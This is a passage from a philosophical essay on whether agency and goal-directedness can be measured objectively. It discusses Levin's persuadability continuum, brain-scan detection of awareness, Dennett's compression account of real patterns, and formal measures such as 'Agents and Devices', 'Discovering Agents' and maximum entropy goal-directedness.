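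Other electrodes may work differently. *Construction, Control, and Application of Cyborg Animal*, a review, distinguishes control through sensory regions of a rat's brain from control through motor regions. If stimulating a motor region makes an untrained rat turn, the experimenter has bypassed learning, and the rat is closer to the clock as far as turning goes. It would still have to find its own footing, as Talwar's rats did when they crossed broken concrete and climbed a tree. Talwar said in Clarke's *Here come the Ratbots* that the rats are "not zombies" and "work with their instincts".

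CBS News quotes Randy Gallistel, a psychologist at Rutgers University, as saying that the possibility of such control "has been obvious for decades". If he was right, rats would have responded to these signals long before anyone built the backpack. The invention changed what experimenters could do with a rat, but not the rat's readiness to respond.

### Patients who follow commands in a scanner

Medicine offers a clear example of an instrument revealing what was already there. The example is not part of the debate about TAME, but it is a useful comparison because the new tool corrected the old verdict.

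In 2006 Adrian Owen and his colleagues reported on a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months. According to Scientific American's *Is Anybody in There?*, they put her in a brain scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis, and an area involved in planning movement became active. When they asked her to imagine walking through her home, areas involved in navigation became active instead.

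Nachev and Husain, and separately Greenberg, argued that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered the brain activity automatically, as a reflex. Owen's team replied in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (2007) that further data and earlier brain-imaging studies ruled this out, and that conscious awareness remained the simplest explanation.

In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) looked for similar responses in 353 adults with brain injuries at six centres. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow, and electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. Of the 241 patients who gave no visible response to commands, 60 (25 per cent) showed a response on fMRI, EEG or both. About half of these 60 already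 showed another sign of awareness at the bedside, such as following an object with their eyes.

The scans also missed most of another 112 patients, who could visibly follow commands or speak intelligibly. Only 43 of them (38 per cent) responded on fMRI or EEG, perhaps partly because the centres had designed their tests to avoid false positives. Agreement between fMRI and EEG was barely better than chance, at 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The proportion of unresponsive patients who responded on a scan ranged from 2 per cent at one centre to 45 per cent at another. Bodien and colleagues think that differences in tasks and recruitment may partly explain this range.

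A patient's result therefore depended heavily on who did the testing and with what. But nobody infers that a patient can follow commands relative to one machine and cannot relative to another. If a woman imagines tennis when a doctor asks her to, she has understood the request, and an examiner who saw no movement in her hands missed it. The cheap device for pigeons, by contrast, would not show that trainers had been wrong to think pigeons could learn.

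### Three ways to repair the rule

A defender of the rule could say that a system's grade depends on the tools people have now. Levin comes close to this in later work, where he defines mental terms by reference to toolkits "shown to be effective for a given system". Anyone can test such a grade, but it would imply that a patient who could follow commands only in a scanner gained the ability when someone invented the scanner, and that the pigeon would lose agency when the device went on sale. Comparisons between systems would also be unfair. People have trained pigeons for a very long time but have barely tried to train flatworm tissue, so a low grade for the tissue might reflect only that lack of practice.

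Grading by ideal tools would resolve the patient's case, because a perfect scanner would have detected her understanding all along. But nobody has ideal tools, so nobody could check a grade. A worse problem is that an ideal device could rewire any brain instantly and without effort, so controlling a human being with it would take no more effort than using an argument. Everything would then move towards the clock end of the continuum, much as a perfect predictor would not need goal models. The defender could prevent this by setting a minimum effort for using the device, but the grade would then depend on that minimum. With the invented figures for the pigeon, training takes less effort than the device if the minimum is 150 hours per bird, but more if it is 50.

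The remaining option is to replace the grade with a profile, a list of which methods work on the system and which works best with each stated set of tools. For the pigeon, part of the profile would look like this:

| Question | Before the device | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Can food rewards teach the pigeon to sort videos? | yes | yes |
| Can a rational argument change its plans? | no | no |
| Would the device control its pecking if someone fitted it? | yes | yes |
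| Which available method is most efficient? | training | the device |

Only the last answer changes, because it refers to what is available. New inventions add lines to the profile without making the old ones false. They can also correct a line, as the scanner did for the patient, if a method turns out to work where people thought it did not.

In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin similarly asks researchers to state each time where on the spectrum they plan to approach a system, and to limit their claim to a particular research effort. He denies that there is a single accurate picture of a system, but he also denies that people can choose whatever picture they like, because each one has to succeed in experiments.

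The profile no longer places systems on a single line, so even the ranking of a pigeon above a thermostat doesn't follow from the list. A pigeon responds to training but has no dial, and the reverse is true of a thermostat. To rank the pigeon higher, someone has to add that responding to training takes more agency than responding to a dial. That is plausible because the pigeon revises its own goals, but this reason concerns how the pigeon works, not how easily anyone can control it.

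TAME provides a basis for such a ranking. When Levin introduces the axis of persuadability, he asks what level of control a system is "amenable" to, given its cognitive apparatus. On this reading, a system's place depends on the most sophisticated method that works on it at all, even if a cruder method takes less effort. The pigeon then keeps its place when the device arrives. So does a thermostat with voice control, because Levin requires that a persuadable system comprehend an argument, and words merely trigger the thermostat. I think this is the better version of his view. It loses some of the rule's appeal, though, because an experimenter can compare the effort two methods take more easily than she can establish that something comprehends.

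Another possibility is to measure what the system does for itself, without reference to the observer's tools. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) suggest in *Cognition all the way down 2.0* that the mark of the cognitive may be how efficiently living systems search for solutions to their problems. The sale of neural devices would not affect how quickly a wild pigeon finds food. But someone still has to decide what the problem is and what counts as solving it, and that decision is part of the choice of frame that Abel and colleagues describe.

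### The same body, ranked for different purposes

Purposes can change the verdict even when the tools stay the same. Suppose a runner breaks her leg. Her surgeon needs her to lie still for two hours while he fixes the bone, and an anaesthetic will achieve that better than any argument. Her trainer then needs her to keep her weight off the leg for six weeks. Sedating her for that long would be dangerous and absurd, while explaining that the bone could shift takes five minutes. She therefore ranks near the clock for the surgeon's purpose and at the human end for the trainer's, even though both may have access to the same drugs and know the same facts about her.

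Levin welcomes this result. He advises hiring an orthopaedic surgeon who thinks the body works as a mechanical machine, but not a psychotherapist who thinks so. He writes that claims about agency are about "us and our intentions" as much as about the system. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) goes further, concluding that the interesting part of agency is the observer, who attributes agency when a simpler description justifies the prediction errors it introduces. An observer who can tolerate few errors may therefore reject a goal model that another observer accepts.

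This is sensible as advice about choosing methods, and it explains why the surgeon and the trainer don't disagree. They want different things from the runner, and each has picked a method that works. But neither has to believe that she has a different amount of agency in the operating theatre than in the gym. The anaesthetic works partly by suspending abilities she had before the operation and will have afterwards.

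The difference matters most when the purpose is bad. A kidnapper may control a captive more efficiently with a locked door than with any argument. If efficiency for the controller's purpose determined how much agency the captive had, the kidnapper would be right to rank him with the clock. Levin would hardly accept this. In *Taming the Technological Dragon, with Michael Levin*, a conversation with Segall, he says that treating systems as simpler than they are can lead to terrible moral lapses, and he agrees that focusing only on prediction and control is a problem. He prefers to ask what relationship with a system is possible and ethical. But the kidnapper can treat the captive as simpler than he is only if the captive's complexity doesn't depend on what the kidnapper wants from him. A profile records one fact about that complexity, that the captive can follow an argument, whether or not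 the kidnapper ever offers him one.

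## Compression as a fact about the system

To answer the charge of observer-dependence, defenders of continuum accounts need a fact about goals that stays the same when observers change their tools or purposes. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposes compressibility. He counts a pattern in data as real if there is a description of the data shorter than a bit-by-bit list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". If a model that attributes goals to an animal shortens the record of what it does, the pattern the model describes is in that record, even if every biologist overlooks it.

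### Bar codes with noise

Dennett illustrates this with six printed frames, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A computer program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones along each row, which gives five black bars. It also changed some dots at random, from about one per cent in the clearest frame to half in the noisiest, where nobody can see any bars.

Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Dennett's alternative is to send the rule for the bars and then list the dots that break it. Suppose the rule takes 40 bits. Giving the position of one dot among 900 takes 10 bits, so a frame with nine wrong dots takes 130 bits. With 90 wrong dots, the list alone takes 900 bits and the method saves nothing, although the bars are still easy to see. The probability-based code from the maze takes far fewer bits.

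| Dots that break the rule | Bits if the sender lists them | Bits with the better code |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 113 |
| 10% | 940 | 462 |
| 25% | 2,290 | 770 |
| 33% | 3,010 | 863 |
| 50% | 4,540 | 940 |

A sender who could only list exceptions would save nothing on the frame with a quarter of its dots wrong, but the pattern is still real because a shorter description exists. The saving also varies by degrees, as continuum accounts need. Geometry Matters shows this with six increasingly noisy checkerboard images by Tyler Millhouse. Each is 65 kilobytes uncompressed, and the compressed files range from 1 to 65 kilobytes.

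Dennett doesn't want to say that the worst frame contains an invisible bar code, even though the same program printed it. But the computer produced its "random" errors with a short routine that gives the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number. The bar rule, the routine and the starting number together might take fewer than 900 bits and reproduce the frame exactly. Dennett notes that such routines are not truly random, but does not apply the point to his own frame. If he had tossed a coin for each dot, the frame would almost certainly have no description that short.

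### Gliders

Dennett's next example is John Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell becomes or stays on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, keeps its state if exactly two are on, and is off otherwise. These rules determine everything that happens on the grid. One pattern of five cells that are on, called the glider, reappears after four ticks, shifted one cell diagonally.

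Suppose a glider crosses an otherwise empty grid of 200 by 200 cells for 400 ticks. Listing every cell at every tick takes 16 million bits. Giving the starting positions of the five live cells takes 80 bits, and the rules generate the rest. Saying that a glider starts at a certain cell and heads south-east takes perhaps 20 bits, plus the bits needed to explain what a glider is and how it moves. With only one glider on the grid, the last two descriptions are similar in length.

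Talking about gliders mainly saves work. Someone using the rules has to update the grid 400 times to find where a glider will be after 400 ticks. Someone who knows that a glider moves one cell diagonally every 4 ticks can just move the shape 100 cells along the diagonal. This shortcut can fail, because stray live cells can destroy a glider, whereas the rules never fail. The saving would be much larger for a chess-playing computer, which someone could in principle build on the grid. An observer who recognised the computer could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of updating trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of ticks.

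### The perfect predictor

A shortcut in prediction matters only to someone who finds the full calculation hard. The philosopher Robert Nozick used this to raise an objection, which Dennett discussed in 1981. Suppose Martians are so good at physics that they can predict share prices by calculating the movements of every particle on Wall Street, and never need to think of anyone as wanting to buy or sell. People then seem to be agents only for observers with limited minds.

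Dennett replies that these Martians would miss a real, objective pattern. They might predict exactly how a stockbroker will move his fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares in General Motors, yet not see that he or someone else could have placed the order in countless other ways with much the same effect on the market.

The Martians could discover this by calculating a thousand variations and finding the same result in each. They would then have all the evidence and lack only a single description covering every case. Dennett's reply therefore doesn't show that a perfect predictor needs to attribute goals to predict anything. But Nozick's objection also requires that the cases have nothing in common except in the eyes of limited observers, and in fact they all have the same effect on the market.

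Dennett also imagines a Martian and a human competing to make predictions. Both overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone as she learns that someone is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour and asks for a bottle of wine. Both predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The human needs only the conversation to predict this, while the Martian has to calculate, among much else, how the car will avoid a collision five miles away. Dennett admits a flaw in the story, since a Martian who bets against someone already treats that opponent as having beliefs. Even without the bet, though, the Martian would need much more information than the human to make the same prediction.

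Whether a goal model gives the shorter description also depends on the record being described. "He wants 500 shares" cannot reproduce a record of the position of every particle in the broker's office. If the record contains only the orders he places in a year, his goals may allow a shorter description of it, whereas a physical description would first have to specify his whole body, which takes far more bits than listing the orders. This is true however intelligent the Martians are, but somebody has to choose the record, and that choice is part of the frame.

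### When two observers are both right

Dennett concedes that two people can find different patterns in the same data and both be right. In his example, Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer. Both make money by betting on what comes next. Suppose they describe the frame with a third of its dots wrong. Jones needs 863 bits. If Brown has found an order in the errors that leaves only 5 per cent of the dots unexplained, recording those dots takes 258 bits, so Brown's description is shorter than Jones's if he can state his pattern in fewer than 605 bits. Counting bits can therefore rank the two patterns, but both are real on Dennett's criterion as long as each description totals less than 900 bits.

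Dennett thinks the same can happen with people. Jones and Brown have different accounts of what a woman, Ella, believes and wants. Brown's account predicts that she will take her own life, and Jones's predicts that she won't. He holds that even her death would not necessarily show that Brown's account was better. Jones may treat his failed prediction as one of the errors he always expected, and Brown has errors of his own.

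Suppose the two men each predict the answers to the same 100 yes-or-no questions about Ella. Both are right on 70 and both are wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 20, and each is right on 10 of those. Each man is right 80 times, so each account reduces the record from 100 bits to about 72, not counting the bits needed to state the account. If the accounts are equally long, compression gives no reason to prefer either.

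A third observer who knew both accounts could shorten the record to about 63 bits by trusting them where they agree and treating the other cases as coin tosses. Stating a second account would probably take more than the 9 bits this saves, but over enough predictions the savings would exceed the bits needed to state it. The best long-run description of Ella would therefore leave open the points on which Jones and Brown disagree. This fits Dennett's earlier remark that when there is no fact about which beliefs someone has, that is itself an objective fact.

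This leaves a limited kind of objectivity. Observers who share a record and a language will agree on how many bits each model saves, and some accounts fail because their supporters have to invent ever stranger excuses, such as that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates. But observers may choose for their own reasons between accounts that do equally well. Dennett expected such ties to be negligible in practice for human beings, because their behaviour is so complex. Ties are more likely for a tissue or a microbe, which does fewer things that could distinguish between accounts.

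### Realist or instrumentalist

Philosophers disagree about whether this makes Dennett a realist, who thinks beliefs and desires exist, or an instrumentalist, who thinks talking about them is only a tool for prediction. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote his 1987 sketch of an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, though in practice we cannot do without the words. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett calls his position "mild realism" and compares beliefs to centres of gravity.

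Dennett's comparison with centres of gravity drew criticism from Peter Smith, who thought they were merely useful fictions, and from Fred Dretske, who thought they were real. Dennett replies by defining another point just as precisely, the centre of the smallest sphere containing every sock he has ever lost. He sets aside whether such abstract points exist. He is interested in why scientists take centres of gravity seriously and would have no use for the centre of his lost socks. At the end of the paper he declines to call his view either realism or instrumentalism.

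Each label fits part of his view. He is a realist about the patterns, which he thinks exist whether or not anyone notices them. But when two accounts of someone's beliefs work equally well and disagree, he denies that there must be a further fact about which is true. A stronger realist would insist that there is.

### Changing the language

A description may be short in one language and long in another, so an observer might still affect the result by choosing the language. Dennett considers a simple case in which someone who had named the six frames A to F could send a whole frame as a single letter. But a general system would need a name for every possible frame of 900 dots, and most of those names would be about as long as the frames themselves.

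Mathematicians define the Kolmogorov complexity of a record as the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Writing K_U(*x*) for the complexity of a record *x* in a programming language U, the invariance theorem states that for any two general-purpose languages U and V there is a constant *c* such that, for every record *x*,

K_U(*x*) ≤ K_V(*x*) + *c*

This is because a programmer can write an interpreter in U that runs any V program. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest V program for a record gives a U program for the same record. The same interpreter works for every record, so its length can serve as *c*. An interpreter written in V gives the corresponding limit in the other direction. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, take this to show that the choice of language does not undermine Kolmogorov complexity as an objective measure.

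The constant hardly matters for long records. If each interpreter takes 1,000 bits, changing the language alters a record's complexity by at most 1,000 bits, which is negligible if the record takes ten million. But in a comparison of two models, the change can lengthen one and shorten the other, so the theorem guarantees a lead only if it exceeds 2,000 bits. In the maze, the goal model led coin flips by 33 bits after 100 trials and gained about half a bit per trial after that, so it would need about 3,800 trials to have a guaranteed lead.

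When the food is always on the left, the habit's lead over the goal model stays at 10 bits however many trials are recorded, so a change of description language could reverse the result at any point.

Suñé and Martínez accept the view that the bias from choosing a reference machine is negligible if the machine is small enough. Requiring a small machine excludes languages designed to make one goal look simple, but it does not help much when two ordinary languages disagree over a gap of 10 bits. An assessor can at least choose the language before seeing the data and check whether the result holds in another.

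### A stricter criterion

Dennett counts a pattern as real if it can be described more briefly than by a bit-by-bit list. In a 2007 book, the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter criterion. A real pattern must be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions about unobserved cases, and no simpler pattern may support the same predictions. They measured simplicity by logical depth, the number of steps a computer needs to produce something from its shortest program. A rival calculation counts only if a physically possible device could carry it out, and the Martians' calculation might not meet that condition.

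Suñé and Martínez show that this definition still admits redundant patterns. They imagine a data set made of two copies of a random 600-megabyte string. The first 200 megabytes of the string are a real pattern, because they occur twice in the data. Adding 200 megabytes of unrelated noise to this pattern produces a longer one that carries no more information about the data. The longer pattern still meets the definition, because no shorter pattern can reproduce the whole data set. They propose that a pattern is dispensable if a simpler one already carries all its information about the data.

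Their version also helps with the perfect predictor. A complete physical description of a mouse and its surroundings includes all the information about where the mouse will go that is in "it is heading for the cheese". But the physical description is far more complicated, so it does not make the goal model redundant. A simple reflex that predicted the same movements would make it redundant. By this standard, DiFrisco and Gawne's mechanisms make a goal model redundant only when they are both simpler and equally informative.

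The result still depends on the data. Suñé and Martínez point out that anyone can make a random string count as real by writing it down twice and calling the two copies a data set. They therefore require data from actual research, but leave open exactly what qualifies.

### Whether every pattern is real

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that no criterion can separate real patterns from spurious ones. For him, a real pattern is evidence of some structure in the world that causes it. Any data set can be split into any pattern plus a remainder, and scientists use many such splits, so some researchers study as a pattern what others treat as noise. Oceanographers find a bulge of about 20 kilometres at the equator in measurements of sea level, and attribute it to the Earth's rotation. In the same measurements they find a difference of about 20 centimetres between the two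 ends of the Panama Canal.

McAllister argues against compression by considering a cause that operates in two experiments with different disturbances. In the first, the pattern the cause produces gives the shortest description of the data. In the second, somebody has arranged the disturbances so that a spurious pattern gives a shorter description. Compression therefore identifies the real pattern in only one of the experiments. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are. This would revive the overattribution objection, because the lectern's desire to stay where it is would be as real a pattern as the mouse's pursuit of cheese.

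The second experiment is less damaging than it looks. If somebody arranges the disturbances so that the data fit a certain pattern, the arrangement causes that pattern, so the pattern is no longer spurious. McAllister himself holds that everything in a data set has some cause. Some patterns also shorten a description more than others. One can split measurements of sea level into a chessboard and a remainder, but the remainder will take about as many bits as the original data, and the chessboard adds to the total. McAllister's objection that any limit on noise would be arbitrary doesn't affect Dennett, who needs no limit because he asks only whether the description is shorter.

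McAllister is right that a cause can operate without making the data any shorter to describe. Dennett's computer program started with the same bars in all six frames, including the one that looks random. Description length is a measure of the recorded data, so it may not reflect everything that produced them.

### From a shorter description to a goal

A goal model can therefore shorten the record of a system's behaviour even if the system doesn't have that goal, as with Heider and Simmel's cardboard triangles. Modelling a goal the system does have can also fail to shorten the record, as when an animal is in a cage too small for it to go anywhere.

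Dennett shows how different processes can produce nearly the same pattern. For a second set of frames, he started with black dots clustered around five positions, without sharp edges. He then repeatedly placed a narrow window, three dots high, at random and gave every dot in it the majority colour. This produced bars much like those in the first set, although only the first program contained an instruction to print ten black dots and then ten white. "Five bars, with some errors" is a short description of both results.

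The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures corresponding to them, just as the first program contains the rule for the bars. Dennett thinks the second set is a better picture of how minds work. In his view, many small processes together produce behaviour that looks neatly rational, without any of them containing the beliefs and desires we use to describe it.

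A goal model may shorten the description of a system that has no goal. An experimenter can partly address this problem by disturbing the system and checking whether the model still works. The cardboard triangles would fail this test because the source of the chase was outside them. Even if a system passes, its goal may remain uncertain, as it does for Armstrong and Mindermann's losing chess player.

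Disturbing a system to see how it responds will not settle the disagreement between Fodor and Dennett. For Dennett, a system has a goal if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behavior. Someone who shared Fodor's view would still look for a structure inside the system that represents the goal. The altered voltage pattern in the two-headed flatworm is a candidate, but biologists could agree that it guides the worm's growth and still disagree about whether it represents anything.

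## Measuring goal-directedness against a stated frame

Two observers who compare description lengths must agree on a record and on a language for stating the models. Some computer scientists have tried to turn the whole comparison into a calculation that gives everyone the same answer for the same behaviour. To do this, they must specify the system's inputs and outputs, the goals it might have and the rival descriptions. According to Abel and colleagues, every assessment of agency depends on choices of this kind. The main proposals differ in whether they give the probability that a system is an agent, a yes-or-no verdict or a score in bits.

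### The odds that a triangle is an agent

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) calculated the probability that a system is an agent rather than a "device", their word for something that reacts to its inputs by a rule. The observer starts with even odds and calculates how probable the observed behaviour is under each kind of description. If the behaviour is ten times as probable under the agent description, the odds become ten to one in favour of an agent.

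Their test system was a yellow triangle on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenters chose its moves. A device description was a table that listed a move for each combination of what was in front of the triangle (six possibilities) and its last move (four possibilities). With 24 combinations and four possible moves, there are about 280 trillion such tables. An agent description gave the triangle the goal of reaching one of the balloons. Both kinds of description allowed for mistakes, and the calculation averaged over different error rates.

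Converted to bits, the results were as follows. The description with fewer bits predicts the path better.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Takes a roundabout route to the blue balloon | 121 | 104 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |
| Changes balloons partway, if agents may switch goals | 93 | 44 |
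| Changes balloons partway, if agents may not switch | 93 | 133 |

The direct route to the magenta balloon gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The roundabout route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet it gives odds of about 98,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the detours. The odds therefore measure the strength of the evidence that the triangle has a goal. A clumsy system can get higher odds than an efficient one, so measuring degrees of agency requires a different quantity.

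The random path shows a problem with allowing only two answers. Treating the four moves as equally likely takes 2 bits per step, or 200 bits in all, so neither description did better than guessing. The calculation still gave a 92 per cent probability that the triangle was a device.

For the path that changes balloons, the triangle looks like a device if the observer requires agents to keep one goal, but like an agent if the observer allows them to switch occasionally, even though the path is the same in both calculations. Orseau and colleagues had a reason to allow switching, since earlier research had found that people often change goals partway along a path.

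They also considered replacing the tables with every possible computer program, and halving a program's prior probability for each extra bit of length. An agent description's advantage over these programs can then never exceed the length of a program that interprets agent descriptions, just as the length of an interpreter limits how much shorter a program can be in one programming language than in another.

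One remedy is to penalise programs for running time as well, so that a device incurs a large penalty for planning. But if agents can plan without this penalty, everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by counting the length of an agent's goal twice. The observed behaviour does not determine whether doubling is the right correction.

### Why somebody has to limit the goals

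The grid world had only four goals, but McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, asked what happens if an observer may attribute any goal and any beliefs. They imagined a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every series of inputs and wants to know whether those responses are the best way to reach some goal in some environment. This is the environment the system supposedly believes it is in, and it may be nothing like the system's real surroundings. Reaching the goal means bringing about a particular event at least once.

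A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that every system fits some attribution of this kind, though it may be as trivial as the zero reward that fits every policy. It also proves the stronger result that for any deterministic system, one that always gives the same response to the same history, there is an attribution under which its actual behaviour is the only best behaviour. On this attribution, the broken thermostat believes that showing anything other than 20°C would ruin its chances for ever. Random behaviour can never be the only best behaviour, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would each do equally well.

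McGregor and colleagues see this as a challenge for *Agents and Devices*, because it means that an observer cannot detect agents by any special feature of their behaviour. The challenge applies to anyone who claims to detect agency without restricting the possible goals. Orseau and colleagues' experiments avoid it because none of their four goals is "do exactly what the triangle did". Their version that penalises length also gives some protection, since the belief attributed to the thermostat must list all its behaviour and so is no shorter than a device description. McGregor and colleagues accept that their own framework cannot rank attributions, and suspect that a ranking would have to account for a system's limited memory and computing power.

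Their framework also shows why an observer can't infer beliefs without assuming a goal. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding on its first step but can't tell whether it did. If it succeeded, it is in a room where pressing lever A would bring a second success. If it failed, it is in a room where pressing lever B would bring its first. A system that needs only one success should press B, even though it is probably in the room where A works. An observer who thought it wanted as many successes as possible would wrongly infer that it believed it was in the room where B works.

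### Changing what an action leads to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

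Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slides the other way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. If it heads left, the probability is 0.30. If the experimenter then changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way three-quarters of the time, heading left gives it the better chance. If the mouse switches to heading left once it has had time to learn about the new ice, its choice depended on what the choice would lead to.

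The experimenter can also test whether the mouse wants the cheese or just wants to be on the right. To do so, she makes the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up. If it then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it wanted to be on the right only to get the cheese.

This test gives a yes-or-no answer, which can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an ordinary thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewired heater, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. For programs that learn from rewards, they likewise count the training process as an agent but usually not the finished program, because it no longer changes.

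The number of agents can depend on the choice of variables. Some learning programs have a "critic", which predicts the reward for each action, and an "actor", which follows the critic's advice. A detailed diagram of such a program contains two agents, because the actor pursues high ratings and the critic pursues accurate ones. A diagram that leaves out the critic contains one agent, which pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both diagrams as accurate. They reject a third, which includes the critic but treats the actor as a mere mechanism, because it would wrongly suggest that the program is not trying to influence its reward.

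Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds every decision and goal, with no false ones, if certain assumptions hold. One is that every agent responds in the best possible way to each change. A real mouse that never got used to the new ice would break that assumption, so the proof would not apply to it. The experimenter must also be able to make the changes, which is easier in software than in the wild.

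### A score in bits for one decision

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a graded measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, who helped to develop MEG, had both worked earlier on *Discovering Agents*.

To calculate MEG for a single decision, the assessor lists the *n* available options and gives each one a utility, a number for how well it serves the goal. The assessor then considers a family of predictions in which the probability of an option with utility *u* is proportional to exp(*βu*). When *β* is zero, all options are equally likely, and as *β* grows, the best option becomes almost certain. Each of these predictions is as random as it can be for a given level of success, which is where the name "maximum entropy"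 comes from. The score uses whichever value of *β* predicts the system's choices best:

MEG = max over *β* of the average of log₂ *p*_β(choice) + log₂ *n*

MacDermott and colleagues calculate the score for a mouse that moves towards cheese with probability 0.8. They use natural logarithms and get 0.19, which is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 1 bit, the maximum for two options.

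The animal in the T-shaped maze reached the food in 90 of 100 trials when the experimenter chose the side at random. The best prediction gives the food side a probability of 0.9. The average of log₂ *p* is then 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or −0.469. Adding log₂ 2, which is 1, gives 0.531 bits. This is the same saving per trial as in the earlier comparison of description lengths, but MEG doesn't subtract the bits needed to state the goal, which the earlier comparison put at 20.

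Suppose a second assessor points out that the animal could also have stayed at the fork, which it never did. Staying brings no food, so it has the same utility as turning the wrong way, and every prediction in the family gives the two failures the same probability. The best prediction is now 0.9 for the food side and 0.05 for each failure. The average of log₂ *p* falls to −0.569, but log₂ 3 is 1.585, so the score rises to 1.016 bits even though the animal's behaviour is the same.

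The score rises because an animal choosing at random among three options would find the food only a third of the time, which makes 90 per cent success more impressive. That is reasonable if the animal could have stayed at the fork. But an assessor could raise a rat's score in the same way by listing an option the rat does not have, such as flying out of the maze. An extra option can also lower the score. If the third option were another route to the food, which the animal never used, random choice would succeed two-thirds of the time and the score would be 0.216 bits. Dividing each score by the maximum for that number of options does not remove the effect, because the score still rises from 0.531 to 0.641 when the assessor adds the option of staying at the fork.

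MEG does not depend on the scale of the utilities. If the assessor doubles every utility, halving *β* gives the same predictions and the same score. MEG is also zero for any goal that the system cannot affect. A thermostat that isn't connected to a heater scores zero for controlling the room's temperature, even if it switches on and off at the right temperatures.

The choice of variables matters more. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic system gets the highest possible score if the assessor looks for goals among the system's own actions. The lectern would get that score if it were said to want to do exactly what it does. They avoid this by measuring a system against variables that exclude its actions, such as where the cheese ends up. But the score may be misleadingly low if the assessor leaves out the variable that the system is pursuing. They therefore describe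 MEG as a measure of the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and note that a system may have goals even when that evidence is missing.

The score also depends on the conditions under which the assessor observes the system. A heater that is stuck on moves the room towards 20°C only when the room is too cold. If that is half the time, the heater scores zero for pursuing that temperature. In a winter when the room is too cold 90 per cent of the time, it scores 0.531 bits, the same as the animal in the maze. A working thermostat scores 1 bit in both cases. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that deliberately changing the conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, may help to distinguish real goals from accidental ones.

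MEG removes one kind of arbitrariness from the method in *Discovering Agents*, which requires someone to label some variables as "mechanisms", such as the slipperiness of the ice, and others as ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position. MacDermott and colleagues show that, under that method, the same situation can contain an agent or no agent depending on whether the diagram includes these labels. MEG doesn't need the labels and gives the same score with or without them.

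### Whether rankings are steadier than scores

An assessor who distrusts the exact figures might still hope that they put systems in the right order. For a goal that an animal either achieves or does not, the MEG formula simplifies. If *s* is how often the animal succeeds and *c* is how often random choice would succeed, then

MEG = *s* log₂(*s*/*c*) + (1 − *s*) log₂((1 − *s*)/(1 − *c*))

Suppose three animals run the T-shaped maze, and none of them ever stays at the fork. The assessor calculates each animal's score twice, once with staying at the fork included as an option and once without it.

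| How often the animal finds the food | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.531 | 1.016 |
| 70% | 0.119 | 0.404 |
| 20% | 0.278 | 0.063 |

Adding the option nearly doubles the top animal's score and more than triples the score of the animal that succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The top animal would stay ahead however many useless options the assessor added, because the score always rises with the success rate for animals that do better than chance.

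With two options, the animal with 20 per cent success scores higher than the one with 70 per cent. This is because MEG scores rise with any predictable relation to the goal, including avoiding it, and this animal avoids the food fairly reliably. With three options, its success rate is closer to chance, so its score falls. MacDermott and colleagues mention that giving a negative score to any system that does worse than chance would fix this. The order would then be the same in both columns.

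Rankings are much less stable when the systems face different options. An animal that finds the food 80 per cent of the time in a three-armed maze scores 0.663 bits, more than the animal that scored 0.531 in the T-shaped maze. If the assessor then counts staying at the fork as a third option in the T-shaped maze, that animal's score rises to 1.116 and the order reverses. Comparisons between species usually involve different tasks, so a ranking of a pigeon against a flatworm could depend on how finely the assessor divided each animal's options.

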